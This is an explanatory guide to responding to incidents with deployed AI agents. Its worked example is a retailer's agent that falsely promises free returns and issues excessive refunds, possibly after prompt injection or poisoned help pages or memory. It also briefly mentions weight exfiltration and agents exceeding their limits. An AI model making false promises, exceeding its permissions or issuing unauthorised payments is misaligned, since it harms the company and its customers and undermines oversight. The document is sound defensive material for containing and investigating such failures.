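In one of Japan AISI's scenarios, a retailer's call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The news spreads on social media and return requests overwhelm the warehouse. The company that built the model reports that the model is working normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing unusual in its logs. The retailer can't tell who is responsible and suspends its use of AI.

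Suppose a better-prepared retailer has the same problem, and its customer-service agent can also issue refunds. Refunds have risen from 40 an hour to 240. Staff don't know whether the cause is a jailbreak, an injection, a bad software update or a real promotion that marketing didn't tell them about. The first hour might go as follows.

| Minute | General measure |
|---|---|
| 5 | The employee on call declares an incident and takes charge |
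| 10 | An engineer revokes the agent's permission to issue refunds |
| 20 | Engineers copy the logs, help pages, agent memory, settings and model version, and stop automatic deletion |
| 25 | A colleague calls marketing and the model's suppliers to ask what changed today |
| 35 | The agent is still promising free returns, so staff switch it to prewritten answers |
| 60 | The person in charge checks that both the refunds and the promises have stopped |

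The team can revoke the permission before copying the evidence, because revoking it doesn't erase any. The team can also learn about the cause from the effect of each measure. If refunds continue after the token has expired, either the agent is using another account or the payment software is at fault.

The retailer also needs to plan for the limits of its fallback, manual review. If five employees can each review 12 refunds an hour, they can handle 60, so at the current rate of 240 requests an hour the backlog grows by 180 an hour. The most useful document the retailer has prepared may be a notice telling customers that refunds will take several days.

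Once the harm is contained, engineers can look for the cause in an isolated copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts. They replay the saved questions and find that the copy makes the false promise 40 per cent of the time. They then change one thing at a time.

| Change to the copy | If the promise disappears | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the help pages | A page is probably the source | Open the playbook for injections or poisoned documents |
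| Clear the agent's memory | A saved entry is probably the source | Open the playbook for poisoned memory |
| Restore yesterday's settings | Somebody's change is probably the source | Undo the change and find out who made it |
| Use the previous model version | The update is probably the source | Roll back and give the supplier the evidence |

With a fault this frequent, ten clean answers in a row would occur by chance only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰), so ten replays per change are enough to guide the team.

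Suppose the agent stops making the promise when engineers remove the help pages, and the logs show that someone edited the returns page at 1:40 p.m. The team opens the injection playbook, but first checks whether the returns page is the whole cause by removing only that page. If the agent still makes the promise, another page probably contains the same text. Without this check, the team would have deleted only the returns page and put a faulty agent back into service.

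The search may also fail to find the cause. If the agent read the false rule on the page and saved it in its memory, removing only the page or only the memory entry leaves the other in place, so each test makes the removed part look harmless. Engineers should then remove everything at once and add the parts back one by one. If the agent still makes the promise with everything removed, none of the retailer's playbooks fits. The team should record the cause as unknown, because choosing the nearest playbook can end the search too early.

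After the first hour, the retailer would move to its short-term containment plan. The refund permission would stay off, staff would check other agents that use the same accounts, and outside specialists would examine the saved copies. Microsoft divides this work into reducing harm within the first hour, searching for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then fixing the source, however long that takes. It also accepts that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. The retailer could then restore ordinary answers under close monitoring but keep a person in charge of refunds.

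### How to divide effort between playbooks and general measures

A team with little time can decide what to prepare first by roughly comparing how much each option would save in a year. If incidents of type *i* happen *fᵢ* times a year and a playbook for them saves *sᵢ* each time, the playbook saves *fᵢsᵢ* a year. For a general measure, the total is the sum of its yearly savings over every type of incident it helps with, including types that nobody has named.

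For example, a playbook for prompt injection might save $3,000 in each of 12 incidents a year, or $36,000. A playbook for model theft might save $200,000 once in 20 years, an average of $10,000 a year. If tested credential revocation saves $2,500 in each of 20 incidents of various kinds a year, it is worth $50,000 and should come first. The savings overlap, though. If half the benefit of the injection playbook came from revoking credentials, the playbook would add only $18,000 a year once revocation was in place.

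An average gives too little weight to harm that a company can't reverse or survive. How fast the harm happens, whether it can be reversed, and how clear the signs are also affect what kind of preparation is useful.

| Incident | Frequency | Time to act | Reversible? | Signs | Prepare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known injection in an email | Often | Minutes | Usually | Clear | A specific playbook, partly automatic |
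| Poisoned training data | Rarely | Days | If clean copies exist | Unclear | Snapshots and records, then a tracing playbook |
| Transfer of model weights to an outsider | Rarely | Minutes | No | Often clear | An automatic block on large transfers |
| Agents that exceed their limits | Rarely | Minutes to hours | Partly | Unclear | Revocation and authority to stop |

When staff have only minutes to respond, the choice between a specific countermeasure and a general one depends on how clear the signs are. If the signs are clear, staff should automate the specific one, such as blocking the transfer of a large model file. If the signs are ambiguous, a general measure is better because it doesn't depend on the right diagnosis. O'Brien and colleagues similarly favour automatic restrictions where an organisation has clearly defined the threat and its threshold, with people able to act when events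 fall outside those definitions.

Teams can easily overestimate how clearly the early signs identify an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance warned that an attack through a customer-facing chatbot can look like an ordinary successful request. A team can check its judgement by giving colleagues the first ten minutes of logs from past incidents and asking which playbook they would open. If they often disagree, the signs aren't clear enough to justify an automatic response, and the team should improve its general measures first.

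### Drills that depart from the plan

An exercise that follows the playbook throughout tests whether staff can carry out instructions, but not whether they notice when the instructions don't apply. Microsoft recommends rehearsing novel scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues want training to prepare staff for risks that nobody has identified yet by covering general severity thresholds, temporary restrictions and whom to alert.

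In-Q-Tel's exercises show one way to prepare without knowing the attack. Participants have 60 minutes to role-play decisions about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects faked videos while officials are using it to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. There is no attacker to block, and switching the tool off could be as harmful as trusting it.

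A company can adapt a familiar scenario by letting the first few signs match a playbook and then changing one important fact, which only the organiser should know about in advance. In a drill for the retailer, the organiser might announce that an email contains an injection. Once the team has deleted the email, false refunds start again for customers who never wrote in. The organiser could also remove a resource by saying that the newest backup won't load or that the supplier isn't answering.

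In some drills, the obvious diagnosis should still be correct. If it is wrong every time, staff will learn to distrust it, which would slow them down in an ordinary attack. Mixing the two kinds of drill makes participants look at the evidence. The organiser can record how long the team took to limit the harm, when someone first questioned the diagnosis, and whether the team widened its containment as a result.

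Part of the drill should use a working copy of the system, because the team can't learn from discussion alone that an access token lasts an hour or that an old model no longer loads. In *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026) of Japan AISI proposes recreating real incidents and checking whether the AI system is ready to detect, analyse, contain and recover from them. He thinks repeating the pre-deployment tests is not enough. Saul would also bring machine-learning engineers into the exercises, because they know the history of the models but may never have taken part in an incident response. Nobody has established how much such practice improves a real response, but if a restoration fails in a drill, the team can fix the fault the same week.

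### Revising the plan after a near-miss

Near-misses provide similar evidence before any harm occurs. The City of San José in California sets up its AI incident response team in advance and defines a *near harm* narrowly. The AI system must have played an important part in events that could easily have caused harm. A factor independent of the system must have prevented that harm, and it must not have been put in place specifically for that purpose.

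Suppose the retailer's agent tries to refund $20,000 for a $20 shirt, and the payment fails only because the account is short of money. San José's definition covers this event because only luck prevented the payment. If a $200 refund limit had blocked it, the definition wouldn't apply, because a safeguard would have worked as intended. The retailer should record both kinds of event. The first calls for a new safeguard at once, while the second shows that the agent is making serious mistakes and that only one safeguard is keeping the money from reaching the customer.

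The review should compare what staff did with what the plan required. If an engineer stopped the refunds by using a colleague's password, the response worked, but the retailer still needs to give the engineer proper access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend asking why the existing threat models did not include the problem and updating them. The retailer might add a playbook if the same event could recur, but changing a general measure often helps more. A limit on every payment that no person has approved would stop the next absurd refund, even if it had a different cause.
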